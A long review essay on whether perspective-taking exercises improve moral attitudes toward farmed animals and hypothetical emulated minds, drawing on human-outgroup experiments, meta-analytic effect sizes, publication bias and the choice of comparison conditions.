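# Perspective taking and moral attitudes toward animals and artificial entities

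## What perspective taking is, and why it might change attitudes toward animals and machines

Perspective taking means actively considering another individual's thoughts and feelings. Social psychologists usually study it by having participants read or listen to someone's story, after giving some of them written instructions to imagine how that person feels. When the person belongs to a stigmatised group, such as people with AIDS or homeless people, participants who get the instructions tend to report slightly better attitudes toward the whole group afterwards. It is much less clear whether the instructions have any effect when the individual is an animal, a robot or a software mind.

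Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) ran the two most direct tests in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*. One was about a farmed pig, and the other was about an emulation, a hypothetical artificial mind made by scanning a human brain and running a software model of it. Both experiments measured how much moral concern people said the group deserves and how much they discounted it because of what it is. The perspective-taking instruction did not improve these attitudes overall in either experiment. But with about ninety people in each condition, the experiments were too small to rule out an effect, and could easily have missed one as small as the effect for human groups.

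Much of the interest in this question comes from the idea of a moral circle, the boundary around the beings to whom people grant moral consideration. Ladak and colleagues trace the idea to Singer, who argued in 1981 that the circle has widened over time, and to Pinker, who suggested in 2011 that perspective taking helped to widen it. Farmed animals are near the edge of the circle today, and artificial minds are at the edge or outside it. If Pinker is right, a few minutes of guided imagining might bring them further in. The result of such an exercise wouldn't settle the historical claim, though, because a change that took generations may have had causes that one article and a set of instructions can't reproduce.

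### What counts as perspective taking

The everyday word for all this is "empathy", but it is too broad. *These Things Called Empathy* (Batson, 2009) lists eight states that people call empathy, including knowing what another person feels, copying their posture and feeling upset at their suffering. Describing the experiments requires more precise terms, which one example can distinguish.

Perspective taking is the mental act of imagining what a situation is like for another individual, called the target. For example, someone reading about a pig that lives in a cage too narrow to turn round in might imagine the pig's stiffness and boredom. Perspective taking doesn't have to come with any particular feeling. A farmer might do it to work out why an animal has stopped eating.

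Empathic concern is a warm feeling toward the pig, something like compassion or sympathy, that may follow perspective taking. Researchers normally measure it by asking people to rate how strongly they felt each emotion on a list, then averaging the ratings for six of them (sympathetic, compassionate, soft-hearted, warm, tender, and moved).

Personal distress is the reader's own upset at the article. They can relieve it by helping the pig, but also by turning the page. The wording of the instruction affects how much distress people feel. In *Perspective-Taking*, Batson, Early and Salvarani (1997) played students a fake radio interview. Students who imagined how the speaker felt experienced empathic concern, while those who imagined themselves in the speaker's place experienced both concern and distress.

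Self-other overlap is how much the reader sees the pig as close to, or part of, themselves. Researchers usually measure it by showing the reader seven pairs of circles, each overlapping more than the last, and asking which pair best depicts their relationship with the pig.

Perspective taking may change a reader's attitude toward a pig even if the reader is wrong about what the pig experiences. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether telling people to take someone's perspective helps them judge what is in that person's mind, with tasks such as telling fake smiles from genuine ones or predicting a spouse's preferences. Two thirds of the people surveyed expected the instruction to help, but it did not consistently improve accuracy. If anything, accuracy fell a little, while confidence sometimes rose. Asking the other person did improve accuracy.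 So an improvement in attitudes toward pigs after the exercise is not evidence that anyone has learned something about pigs.

### How imagining one individual could change attitudes to a group

The two main accounts differ over what imagining another's perspective causes. In *Empathy and Attitudes*, Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997) proposed three steps. Imagining the feelings of a member of a stigmatised group who is in need produces empathic concern for that person. This concern leads people to value that person's welfare more. If group membership is a salient part of the person's trouble, people also come to value the group's welfare more.

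The doubtful step, as Batson and colleagues acknowledge, is the spread of feeling from an individual to the group. People may treat the individual as an exception and keep their opinion of the group. Or the good feeling may be real but too diluted across the group to notice.

In their first experiment, 96 female students heard an interview with "Julie", a fictitious young woman with AIDS, after being told either to imagine her feelings or to remain objective and detached. The students who imagined her feelings reported better attitudes toward people with AIDS (for half the students, toward young women with AIDS), averaging 6.93 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.41 for the detached group. Self-reported concern statistically accounted for over 70 per cent of the difference. That fits the account, but the students were not assigned to feel concern, so something else that rises along with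 it could be responsible. In *Empathic Experience and Attitudes Toward Stigmatized Groups*, Tarrant and Hadert found that empathy for one member of a stigmatised group was associated with better attitudes toward both that group and a second one.

A farmed pig meets the salience condition about as well as any target could. It is in the cage because it is a pig.

On the other account, perspective taking makes the target seem more like oneself. In *Effect of perspective taking on the cognitive representation of persons* (Davis, Conklin and colleagues, 1996), participants said which traits described them, and some later took a stranger's perspective. Those participants credited the stranger with more of their own traits than the others did, mostly positive ones. *Perspective-Taking* (Galinsky and Moskowitz, 2000) extended the idea to groups. People favour their own group partly because they associate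 it with themselves, so they should also feel some goodwill toward a stranger they come to associate with themselves, and perhaps toward the stranger's group. In one of the paper's experiments, perspective taking reduced stereotyping of the elderly and increased the overlap between how participants saw themselves and how they saw the elderly.

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, went further and argued that overlap explains the helping usually attributed to concern. They asked 90 students to think of someone, ranging from a near stranger to a sibling, imagine that this person had just been evicted, and say how much help they would give. In this study and two others, concern no longer affected willingness to help once the researchers accounted for "oneness", their term for overlap. The studies measured willingness to help one individual,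 so the result bears only indirectly on attitudes to groups.

Accounts also conflict on whether overlap takes effort. Galinsky and Moskowitz cite Davis and colleagues for the claim that overlap survives distraction, and treat it as largely automatic. But the abstract by Davis and colleagues reports that a distracting memory task significantly reduced overlap for all traits. If so, a half-attentive participant in an online survey may experience little overlap.

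The two accounts have been hard to separate because they mostly predict the same thing for human targets. Their predictions may differ more for other targets. Concern requires only that the reader think the pig can fare well or badly, whereas overlap requires that the pig be in some way like the reader, and the traits people use to describe themselves, such as conscientious or witty, are hard to apply to a pig. Overlap should be easier with an emulation, because a copy of a human mind ought to share many of the reader's traits, but concern is harder because the reader may well doubt that it feels anything. Both processes could also occur at once, and Ladak and colleagues measured both.

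### The argument for transfer

The reasoning that led Ladak and colleagues to expect an effect comes to this:

1. Perspective taking improves attitudes toward human outgroups.
2. Attitudes toward animals and artificial entities rest on much the same psychology as attitudes toward human outgroups.
3. So perspective taking should improve attitudes toward animals and artificial entities.

The argument is by analogy, so its conclusion could be false even if both premises are true. The first premise is reasonably well supported, though the average effect is small. Ladak and colleagues cite experiments on race, gender, age and disability, and several on a nonhuman target, the natural environment. They describe animals as "yet-to-be-studied", which is slightly too strong, because Batson and colleagues had already cited a 1981 experiment by Shelton and Rogers in which empathy for whales made people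 more willing to help save them.

Most of the support for the second premise is correlational and concerns speciesism, the practice of giving an individual less moral weight because of its species. *The Moral Standing of Animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) found that people who score higher on speciesism also score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia. Among 1,566 Dutch participants in *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, prejudice against human groups was correlated with a range of attitudes and behaviours around eating meat, and most of the correlations held after controls for factors such as education and political orientation. *Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice* (Dhont, Hodson and Leite, 2016) used studies in Belgium, Britain and the United States to test whether speciesism and ethnic prejudice both stem from a desire for some groups to dominate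 others.

Correlations like these show that the same people tend to hold both kinds of attitude, but not that the same intervention will shift both. A shared root in a preference for hierarchy slightly weakens the argument, because the process Batson describes works through concern for one individual and leaves that preference unchanged. Caviola and colleagues also found that people's speciesism scores barely changed over four weeks, as one would expect of a settled outlook.

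Evidence from interventions is more relevant but scarcer. Ladak and colleagues cite Auger and Amiot (2019), who improved attitudes toward animals in some contexts through imagined contact, in which people picture an encounter with a member of another group. For machines, they cite Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt (2012) and Fraune (2020), who found that how much people discriminate against robots depends on whether researchers present the robots as members of the participants' own group or of another. Wullenkord and colleagues (2016) found that contact made people more willing to interact with robots. These findings suggest that some of the psychological processes in human group relations also apply to non-humans. Still, people can be willing to interact with a robot without feeling moral concern for it.

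### Where the analogy is weakest

Nobody who listened to Julie doubted that she had feelings, but a reader may be unsure what confinement is like for a pig, and may think that an artificial entity has no feelings to imagine. Following the instruction then means pretending, and any concern this produces may fade when the reader considers how much the entity really matters. Alternatively, imagining a mind in detail may make people more willing to believe it exists. Low initial concern also leaves more room for improvement. McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* that instructions to imagine might work better for members of other groups, for whom people feel less to begin with, but their data did not support this.

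Eyal and colleagues found that only conversation reliably improved accuracy, but a pig cannot tell people when they have imagined its experience wrongly. A chatbot will answer questions about its feelings, but it is unclear whether its answers describe anything real. The lack of reliable correction probably matters less for whether attitudes change than for whether they should, because someone who imagines a pig's experience wrongly can feel just as sorry for it.

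Self-interest may also keep attitudes toward animals and machines from changing. Most people eat animals, and the emulation in the second experiment was a factory worker that humans had made for their own use. Batson and colleagues say that attitudes are held in place partly by the prospect of burdensome obligations and of losing one's relative advantage. Both apply fairly strongly to a meat eater who starts to care about pigs. Leite, Dhont and Hodson (2018), in *Longitudinal effects of human supremacy beliefs and vegetarianism threat on moral exclusion*, followed 219 Americans for 16 months and found that feeling threatened by vegetarianism predicted the later exclusion of cows and pigs (and, unexpectedly, chimps and dolphins) from moral concern. People also benefit from mistreating other people, so this is a difference of degree, but the students in Batson's experiment gave up nothing by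 thinking better of people with AIDS.

### Standardised effects and confidence intervals

Researchers measure attitudes on scales of different lengths, so a gain of half a point can be large on one and trivial on another. To compare results across scales, they divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. The result is a standardised effect, called d, or g after a small correction for sample size.

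McAuliffe and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which people read about a person in need. Those given no instructions averaged 5.67 on a seven-point scale of empathic concern, and those told to remain objective averaged 5.07. The standard deviation was about 1.18, so the standardised effect is 0.60 divided by 1.18, or 0.51. Psychologists conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.2 a small one. With an effect of 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the lower-scoring group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

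Any such figure varies from one sample to another. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses the uncertainty this variation creates. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true effect. With roughly 170 people in each group, the interval around that 0.51 runs from about 0.29 to 0.73. It excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant.

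How informative an interval that includes zero is depends on its width. When McAuliffe and colleagues pooled the experiments that compared instructions to imagine another's feelings with no instructions, the effect on empathic concern was 0.08, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.17. This null result is fairly informative because the interval leaves little room for more than a small effect. In an experiment with ninety people in each group, the interval extends about 0.29 on either side of the estimate, so even if the two groups' averages were identical, the true effect could still be 0.2 in either direction.

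## How large the effect is for human groups

In the doctoral thesis *Do You See What I See?*, Buonaiuto (2024) pooled 147 experiments on human groups, with 21,841 participants, and found that perspective taking improves attitudes by about 0.19 standard deviations on average. This average is a better benchmark for results on pigs or emulations than the effects in the experiments that first drew attention to perspective taking, which were two or three times as large.

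### The founding experiments

Batson and colleagues ran three experiments, each on a group that their students viewed less favourably than the last. In the first, students who imagined Julie's feelings scored about half a point higher on the nine-point attitude scale than students who stayed detached. Calculated from the reported test statistic, the standardised effect is about 0.46, with an interval from roughly 0.06 to 0.87.

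The researchers also varied how Julie had caught the virus. Half the students heard that she probably got it in hospital after a car crash, and half heard that she had slept with several men one summer without protection. Making Julie responsible for her infection did not reliably weaken the effect on attitudes. But among students who heard about the unprotected sex and then rated "young women with AIDS", those who had imagined Julie's feelings averaged lower (6.08) than the detached students (6.30), the reverse of the expected result. With twelve students in each cell, this could easily be noise. Batson and colleagues suggest that the story made students who had taken the same risk uncomfortable, so they distanced themselves from Julie.

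In the second experiment, 46 students listened to "Harold Mitchell", a fictitious homeless man, talk about poverty and loneliness on the streets. Students who imagined his feelings averaged 6.75 on attitudes toward homeless people, compared with 5.94 for those who stayed detached, an effect size of about 0.66. Imagining his feelings also improved their opinions of Harold himself. Some students read that Harold had lost his job through illness, and others that he had got tired of working and quit. Students liked Harold less if he had quit, but their attitudes toward homeless people in general did not reliably differ.

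The third experiment tested the hardest case, attitudes toward convicted murderers. Sixty students heard "James Stevens" describe how he shot his neighbour after a long feud. Imagining his feelings increased empathic concern for him, but the two groups hardly differed on the eight-item scale of attitudes toward convicted murderers (4.48 and 4.20, an effect below about 0.26 and not significant). Only the most general item, on overall feelings toward murderers, differed significantly. One to two weeks later, a woman phoned all sixty students, supposedly for a class survey on prison reform, and Batson and colleagues found strong evidence of better attitudes among those who had imagined James's feelings.

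Oddly, the effect was clearer after two weeks than after five minutes. Perhaps students resisted sympathy for a murderer while they could see that someone was trying to produce it, and stopped resisting once nothing connected the questions to the tape. The difference could also be due to chance or to the different wording of the questions in the phone survey.

Galinsky and Moskowitz used another exercise, the "day in the life" essay, which later became common. They showed students a photograph of an elderly man and had them write about a typical day in his life. Some wrote without further guidance, some tried to avoid stereotypes, and some took his perspective, writing as if they were him. In the first experiment, with 37 students, raters judged the perspective takers' essays much less stereotyped than the unguided ones (4.4 against 6.8 on a nine-point scale) and more positive. But the essay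 was both the exercise and the measure, and someone writing as an old man will probably write about him kindly, whatever they think of old people.

Their second experiment avoids this problem. After some unrelated questionnaires, 82 students rated elderly people in general in what they believed was a separate study. On five stereotyped traits, such as "dependent" and "dull", perspective takers gave an average rating of 3.99 out of 7, compared with 4.53 for the unguided writers. The difference between perspective takers and everyone else was roughly 0.6 standard deviations.

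The third experiment used groups with no history. The researchers told 40 students that they tended to overestimate the number of dots on a screen, and had a quarter of them write about a day in the life of an underestimator. On a scale from 10 to 70, students who wrote nothing rated overestimators ten points above underestimators. Among those who wrote about an underestimator, the gap was less than a point. Galinsky and Moskowitz attribute this mainly to higher opinions of underestimators. In their figures, however, slightly more than half of the change came from lower ratings of overestimators, and with ten students in each condition, the rise for underestimators was not quite statistically significant. A smaller gap between groups therefore doesn't necessarily mean more goodwill toward the outgroup.

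The usual reference for race is *Perspective taking combats automatic expressions of racial bias* (Todd, Bodenhausen and colleagues, 2011). In the first three of its five experiments, participants who had taken the perspective of a Black person showed more positive automatic evaluations, the quick associations that people make without deliberating. According to Macmillan's textbook figure *Reducing Prejudice With Perspective Taking*, white participants in the control condition sat at a distance from a Black interviewer, while those who had vividly imagined a day in the life of a young Black man did not. These results are valuable because they are harder to fake than answers on a questionnaire.

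Experiments of this kind often had very few participants. In *Perspective Taking Undermines Stereotype Maintenance Processes* (Todd, Galinsky and Bodenhausen, 2012), 32 students read about the hostile and kind acts of a young Black man called Robert while either imagining being him or staying objective. Perspective takers later remembered more of the kind acts. The effect size was 0.89, but its interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.6, so the effect could be small or very large.

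Small samples also explain part of the gap between these results and the average of 0.19. In an experiment the size of the one with Julie, a difference reaches statistical significance only if it is at least about 0.4. If the true effect were 0.19, such an experiment would detect it about 15 per cent of the time, and when it did, the estimate would be at least twice the true value. Journals have traditionally preferred significant results, so the early literature was likely to contain the overestimates. Batson's true effects may still have been larger than 0.19, because Julie's interview was moving, AIDS was central to it, and the comparison group was actively trying not to get caught up in her feelings.

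### The average across 147 studies

Buonaiuto looked for experiments that had people take the perspective of another group or one of its members, then measured attitudes, behaviour or a sense of closeness. The 89 qualifying papers date from 1972 and from 2000 to 2021. They don't include Batson's 1997 experiments, perhaps because Buonaiuto excluded attempts to evoke sympathy or compassion directly. The average is therefore a nearly independent check on those experiments.

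The table below gives the main results. The rows for instructions and for ways of delivering the exercise combine attitudes and behaviour, though most of the data are on attitudes.

| | Comparisons | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | | | |
| Attitudes | 143 | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Behaviour | 18 | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.24 |
| Closeness to the group or its members | 19 | 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
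| **Instruction** | | | |
| Imagine-other, about an individual | 99 | 0.24 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Imagine-other, about a group | 16 | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Imagine-self | 49 | 0.07 | about −0.03 to 0.17 |
| **Delivery** | | | |
| Writing task | 55 | 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.45 |
| Reading a narrative | 41 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Watching a video | 21 | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| Computer avatar | 13 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.16 |

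The thesis prints an interval of −0.19 to 0.16 for the imagine-self row. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the interval is not centered on the estimate of 0.07 and is much too wide for the reported standard error of 0.05. The table instead uses an interval calculated from that standard error.

An effect of 0.19 is small. On Batson's nine-point scale, it would be a gain of about a fifth of a point, compared with the half point that Julie's listeners gained.

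Buonaiuto's estimate for behaviour, such as donating money, signing a petition or choosing a seat, is lower still and not significant. But only 18 comparisons measured behaviour, and the estimates for attitudes and behaviour do not differ significantly, so they don't establish that perspective taking changes attitudes but not behaviour. Some experiments have found an effect on behaviour. In *Empathy, attitudes, and action*, by Batson, Chang and colleagues, students listened to a convicted heroin addict and dealer, then could recommend that student funds go to an agency helping drug addicts. Those whom the researchers had led to feel empathy did more for the agency. However, recommending how to spend a common fund requires little personal sacrifice, so the result is weak evidence about behaviour that requires more, such as giving up meat.

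The differences between instructions are more useful to someone designing an experiment. Imagining how another person feels worked better than imagining oneself in that person's place, a statistically significant difference. Instructions about a whole group had the highest average effect, but it did not differ reliably from the average for instructions about an individual. A benefit from targeting the group would make sense, since researchers measure attitudes toward the group, and feeling for one member has to extend to the group before it can change those attitudes. Similarly, Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, found that contact in person improved attitudes and behaviour toward the people met more than toward their group.

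These comparisons are between studies that were not randomly assigned to instructions. The average effect is about zero in experiments with avatars, where participants see a scene through a computer-generated body. Many of these experiments presumably put participants in the other person's place, so the low averages for avatars and for imagine-self instructions may partly come from the same studies. Galinsky and Moskowitz also found sizeable effects with an imagine-self instruction, which told students to write as if they were the elderly man. Buonaiuto notes that Todd, Bodenhausen and colleagues tested both kinds of instruction and found less racial bias with each, with no meaningful difference between them.

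Imagine-self instructions made people feel closer to the other group (0.36, from nine comparisons) but barely changed their attitudes. Avatars increased closeness even more (0.43, from three comparisons) and did not change attitudes. Buonaiuto's measure of closeness includes self-other overlap, which Galinsky and Moskowitz regard as the cause of better attitudes. If they are right, it is puzzling that attitudes improved so little. However, there are few studies, and most of those that measured closeness did not contribute to the attitude figures, so these results cast doubt on the overlap account but do not refute it.

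### Whether the effect is well replicated

Researchers have found the effect many times, but they have mostly varied the procedure, using a new group, story or questionnaire each time. A direct replication, which repeats the original procedure as closely as possible, is a better test of whether a particular finding was real. The pooled studies support the general claim that perspective taking can improve attitudes toward human groups, since an interval from 0.13 to 0.25 is well above zero. They are much weaker evidence that the next experiment will find an improvement.

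The results differ between studies by far more than chance would produce. Buonaiuto attributes about 74 per cent of the variation between studies to real differences in the effect. In the thesis's models, the true effect varies from study to study with a standard deviation of about 0.28, which is larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them are below zero and about one in eight are above 0.5. The true effect in a single experiment with a new group could therefore fall anywhere in that range.

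The figure of 0.19 may also be too high. Buonaiuto assessed 20 of the studies for risk of bias and had concerns about the selection of reported results in 92 per cent of cases, because the researchers could have analysed their data in several ways. Another 73 papers did not report the numbers needed to compute an effect, and Buonaiuto could obtain them for only 39. Tests also found signs of publication bias, though its direction is unclear. Buonaiuto describes bias in both directions and warns that the averages may be overestimates, but the printed sign of the main test would mean that smaller studies found weaker effects, the reverse of the usual pattern. Buonaiuto gives no corrected estimate.

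Research on contact between groups shows how much such a correction can lower an estimate. Earlier meta-analyses put the effect of contact at roughly 0.2 to 0.4, but Lowe found about 0.1 in 41 preregistered experiments, in which researchers had publicly named their main outcomes beforehand. A similar drop would bring the effect of perspective taking to 0.1 or less. It might not fall that far, because contact programmes are messier to run than a reading exercise, and the proportional drop in one literature need not hold in another. But it would be unwise to treat 0.19 as a cautious estimate.

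About 59 per cent of the studies had no manipulation check, a measure of whether participants did what the instruction asked. When such a study finds no effect, it is impossible to tell whether perspective taking failed or participants didn't do it. Only ten studies, about 7 per cent, collected follow-up data, so the average describes attitudes within minutes of the exercise. The few long-term results are encouraging but old. Besides the phone survey about murderers, Batson and colleagues describe a 1972 experiment by Clore and Jeffery in which students spent an hour going round campus in a wheelchair or watched someone else do so. Their attitudes toward disabled people were more positive straight afterwards and on a disguised measure four months later.

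About three quarters of the studies used only students, and about three quarters took place in the United States or Canada. When told to imagine someone's feelings, students who take part for course credit with a researcher watching may try harder than adults taking an online survey.

### When the exercise fails or backfires

If true effects vary as much as the pooled studies suggest, some versions of the exercise should make attitudes worse. Buonaiuto checked for this by splitting the results by group. Attitudes and behaviour improved reliably toward Black people, elderly people, women, Palestinians, Asian people, Muslims and the victims of colonial injustices. They did not improve reliably toward eleven other groups, including immigrants, refugees, gay and transgender people, political opponents, people with mental illness and, despite the earlier result with Harold Mitchell, homeless people.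 Attitudes toward people with disabilities became significantly worse.

In this list, "no reliable improvement" often means that there was too little data to find one. About 40 per cent of the studies were about Black people or elderly people, and most other groups had fewer than ten studies each. The result for disability comes from four studies and contradicts the wheelchair experiment. Testing this many groups separately is likely to produce one or two surprising results by chance.

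Buonaiuto then tested a more general explanation. People tend to feel threatened by groups they see as cold but competent, so perspective taking might be weakest, or even harmful, for those groups. Three experts rated how participants in each study would have seen the group. As predicted, effects were somewhat larger for groups seen as warm. But they were also larger for groups seen as competent, which was the opposite of the prediction, and the combination of cold and competent made no difference. Together the ratings explained about 2 per cent of the variation. A group's reputation may matter, but these ratings barely help predict how well the exercise will work with a given group.

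Clearer cases of backfire involve participants' own loyalties. Buonaiuto describes an experiment by Tarrant and colleagues (2012) in which students took the perspective of someone from another university. Those who identified strongly with their own university viewed the other one more negatively afterward. In another experiment, by Berndsen and colleagues (2018), perspective taking provoked resistance in people who glorified their nation and increased their hostility to refugees. An average over all participants would partly hide these differences between people.

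Perspective taking can also backfire by making people think about how they are seen. Someone who imagines how a member of a minority sees the world may start to wonder what that person thinks of them, expect to be disliked, and become defensive. The Association for Psychological Science's *I Totally Empathize With You…Sometimes* reports research in which this happened during real interactions between ethnic groups, although thinking about a group in the abstract can have different effects. This is presumably less likely with a pig, because few people worry about what a pig thinks of them, but it could happen with an artificial mind that people believe can feel resentment.

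Some people may be bad at perspective taking. Kende (2024), in *When the shoe does not fit*, tested this in Hungary with a role-playing book called the "Gypsy Maze", in which the reader makes choices as a Roma teenager. Kende ran a pilot study with high school students, then two experiments with 982 university students. In the first experiment, students who habitually take other people's perspectives expressed less prejudice against Roma after the book than students in the control conditions, while students who rarely do so expressed more. One explanation is that weak perspective takers blame the character for the bad outcomes.

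The second experiment was designed to repeat and explain this result, but the book had no effect on either kind of student. Neither the benefit nor the harm replicated, so it would be a mistake to cite the first experiment alone as proof that perspective taking makes some people more prejudiced. Together, the experiments show that an engaging, realistic exercise about a widely disliked group can fail to have any effect, even with a fairly large sample.

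People may also decline to take a group's perspective at all. *When Will People Engage in Perspective‐Taking?* (2026) reports two surveys, of 213 and 886 people, on how willing and able they felt to take the perspective of various marginalised groups. In the larger survey, people who felt threatened by how different a group was from themselves said they were less willing and less able to do so. People tended to feel less of this threat from groups they thought were seen as warm, competent and moral. But those who saw a group as a threat to their values said, if anything, that they were better able to take its perspective.

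These surveys were correlational, and people who report reluctance in a questionnaire may still comply when an experimenter asks them to take another's perspective. Still, dissimilarity seems the obstacle most likely to matter more outside our species, because a pig or a software mind is a different kind of being, while a refugee or a homeless man differs from most readers in circumstances. If a sense of difference discourages people from trying, the average effect for nonhuman targets could be smaller than 0.19 even if perspective taking works just as well for everyone who does it. Without a manipulation check, a researcher couldn't tell whether a smaller effect meant that perspective taking worked less well or that fewer people tried it.

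### The benchmark

A sensible first guess for the effect in an experiment on a new target is about a fifth of a standard deviation. A slightly higher guess could be justified if participants read about one individual and imagine how it feels, because the closest averages for humans are 0.24 for that instruction and 0.22 for reading a narrative. But the published studies are probably biased upward, which is a reason to guess lower, and the figures are too uncertain to justify fine adjustments.

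A null result for animals or machines shows that the exercise works less well for them than for human groups only if the confidence interval excludes the human average of 0.2. That takes a far larger sample than most of the founding experiments had. An estimate of 0.5 would be more than twice the human average and should be replicated before readers believe it.

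## Choosing the instructions and the comparison group

The effect of perspective taking is a difference between two groups, so its size depends on what both groups do. In the usual experiment, the comparison group tries to stay detached. This detachment seems to account for most of the difference in empathic concern, so we should expect a smaller effect from simply asking people to imagine how a pig or an emulation feels.

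### The standard procedure

McCullough, one of McAuliffe's co-authors, writes in the blog post *Empathy* that the social psychologist Ezra Stotland first used written instructions to encourage empathy in 1969. Researchers have used much the same procedure since. They randomly assign each participant one of several instructions, give everyone the same account of an individual in difficulty, and ask about emotions and attitudes immediately afterwards. Since the groups differ only in their instructions and by chance, any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the instructions.

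Ladak and colleagues used this procedure with an article about a pig's confinement in a crowded indoor space, the harm to its body and mind, and its slaughter. In the emulation experiment, participants first read some background on the technology, because few would have known what an emulation was.

Every group reads the article, so the experiment measures only what an instruction adds to it. If the article alone makes people much more concerned about pigs, all the groups' averages rise together and the experiment shows no effect. To measure the article's effect, researchers would need another group that reads about something else.

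### What the instructions ask for

McAuliffe and colleagues reproduce a typical set of instructions for listening to a radio interview. In the imagine-other version, listeners are asked to imagine how the speaker feels about what has happened and how it has affected the speaker's life. In the imagine-self version, they are asked to imagine how they would feel in that situation and how it would affect their own lives. In the stay-objective version, they are asked to be as objective as they can and not to get caught up in what the speaker has been through or feels.

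Anyone reusing these instructions should check two details. The imagine-self version printed by McAuliffe and colleagues ends by telling listeners to concentrate on how the speaker feels, which contradicts the rest of it and is probably a copying error. Also, both imagine versions, but not the stay-objective version, tell listeners not to worry about taking in all the information, so the groups may differ in how much they learn as well as in how much they imagine.

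Ladak and colleagues avoided both problems. They used only an imagine-other instruction and replaced the remark about information with a request to "feel the full impact of what the pig has been through". But the new wording comes close to asking for an emotion, so a participant who then reports feeling moved may partly be doing as they were asked.

Imagine-self and imagine-other instructions produce similar amounts of empathic concern. When McAuliffe and colleagues pooled 19 comparisons, imagine-other instructions produced 0.12 standard deviations more, and most corrections for publication bias reduced the difference. The instructions differ more in their other effects. Imagine-self instructions also cause personal distress, and in two small studies they produced more self-other overlap than imagine-other instructions did (Myers, Laurent and Hodges, 2014, *Perspective taking instructions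 and self-other overlap*).

Imagine-other instructions are the better default for a study of moral attitudes, because in Buonaiuto's data they improved attitudes toward human groups, while imagine-self instructions barely did. Imagine-self instructions are also ambiguous when the target is a pig. A reader could imagine being a pig, or being a human in a pig's cage, who would suffer from humiliation and from knowing about the slaughterhouse. An experimenter who wants to study self-other overlap might still choose imagine-self instructions, but would have to say which of the two the reader should imagine.

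### Why two groups are not enough

Suppose that people who imagine a target's feelings average 5 on a seven-point scale of empathic concern, and people who stay objective average 4. The instruction to imagine may have raised concern from 4 to 5. Or people given no instruction may also have averaged 5, and the instruction to stay objective lowered concern to 4. Or each instruction may have shifted concern half a point from 4.5. The two averages are the same in all three cases, so they can't show which explanation is right.

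A third group that gets the story without guidance on how to read it distinguishes these possibilities. An average of 4 in this group would mean that imagining raised concern, and an average of 5 would mean that detachment lowered it.

People who receive no instructions may still take a victim's perspective by imagining her feelings. McAuliffe and colleagues cite experiments by Davis and others (2004) in which participants who responded naturally to a victim reported the same other-directed thoughts and feelings as participants who deliberately took her perspective. Only participants who were trying not to consider the victim's feelings commonly thought about things other than her plight, such as her appearance.

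### What the pooled experiments found

McAuliffe and colleagues collected 177 effects from 85 papers. Each effect was the difference between two instruction conditions in self-reported empathic concern, not attitudes. The targets were all people in distress or need whom the researchers presented as real. Only three effects came from comparing imagine-self instructions with no instructions, which was too few to pool. The table below shows the results for the other 174. Its last column gives the lowest and highest of eight estimates that correct for publication bias in different ways.

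| Comparison | Effects | Difference in concern (g) | 95% interval | Range after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine-other minus stay-objective | 107 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 | 0.05 to 0.67 |
| Imagine-self minus stay-objective | 17 | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 | 0.34 to 0.65 |
| No instructions minus stay-objective | 13 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Imagine-other minus imagine-self | 19 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | −0.03 to 0.12 |
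| Imagine-other minus no instructions | 18 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

People who imagined the target's feelings reported much more concern than people who stayed objective, but hardly more than people with no instructions. Staying objective seems to lower concern more than imagining the target's feelings raises it.

The gap between imagining and no instructions (0.08) and the gap between no instructions and staying objective (0.45) add up to 0.53, but the gap between imagining and staying objective in the table is 0.68. The two figures would roughly match if every row came from the same experiments. The rows come from different sets of studies, and most of the 107 experiments behind the 0.68 had no uninstructed group. Those experiments may have used stories that were more moving, or journals may have been more selective about which of them to publish.

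McAuliffe's preregistered 2018 experiment avoids the problem because it included all four conditions, with 657 participants. Uninstructed people reported 0.51 standard deviations more concern than people who stayed objective, and people who imagined the target's feelings reported 0.19 more than uninstructed people. The gap between imagining and staying objective was 0.69, and here too, most of it came from detachment lowering concern. But the interval around the 0.19, calculated from the group sizes, runs from about −0.03 to 0.41, so this experiment alone doesn't rule out a modest benefit from imagining.

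### How far publication bias could change the picture

Publication bias is most likely in the comparison between imagining and staying objective, which has the most data. Of the 107 experiments that made this comparison, 90 found a significant difference. That is more than expected for experiments of their size, even if the true effect is as large as the average estimate.

Statisticians disagree about how best to correct for this, so McAuliffe and colleagues applied all eight corrections and compared the results. The corrections gave different estimates for imagining versus staying objective. The lowest, 0.05, comes from a method that plots each study's effect against its margin of error and extrapolates to a study with no error. Taken alone, it would mean that the instructions have almost no effect. Some of the highest estimates come from methods that assume journals reject studies whose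 main result is not significant. That assumption may be wrong here, because empathic concern was usually measured to check that the instructions had worked, not as the main result.

McAuliffe and colleagues settle on a medium-sized effect by comparing the rows of the table. Uninstructed people report clearly more concern than people told to stay objective, and people told to imagine the target's feelings report at least as much as uninstructed people, so it would be strange if imagining and staying objective produced the same concern. This is a good argument, and three of the corrected estimates for the gap between imagining and staying objective (0.47, 0.49 and 0.52) are close to the 0.53 implied by the other two rows. However, it depends on only 13 comparisons between no instructions and staying objective.

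The main conclusion for an experimenter depends less on the choice of correction. Every estimate of the effect of imagining, compared with receiving no instructions, lies between 0.03 and 0.10.

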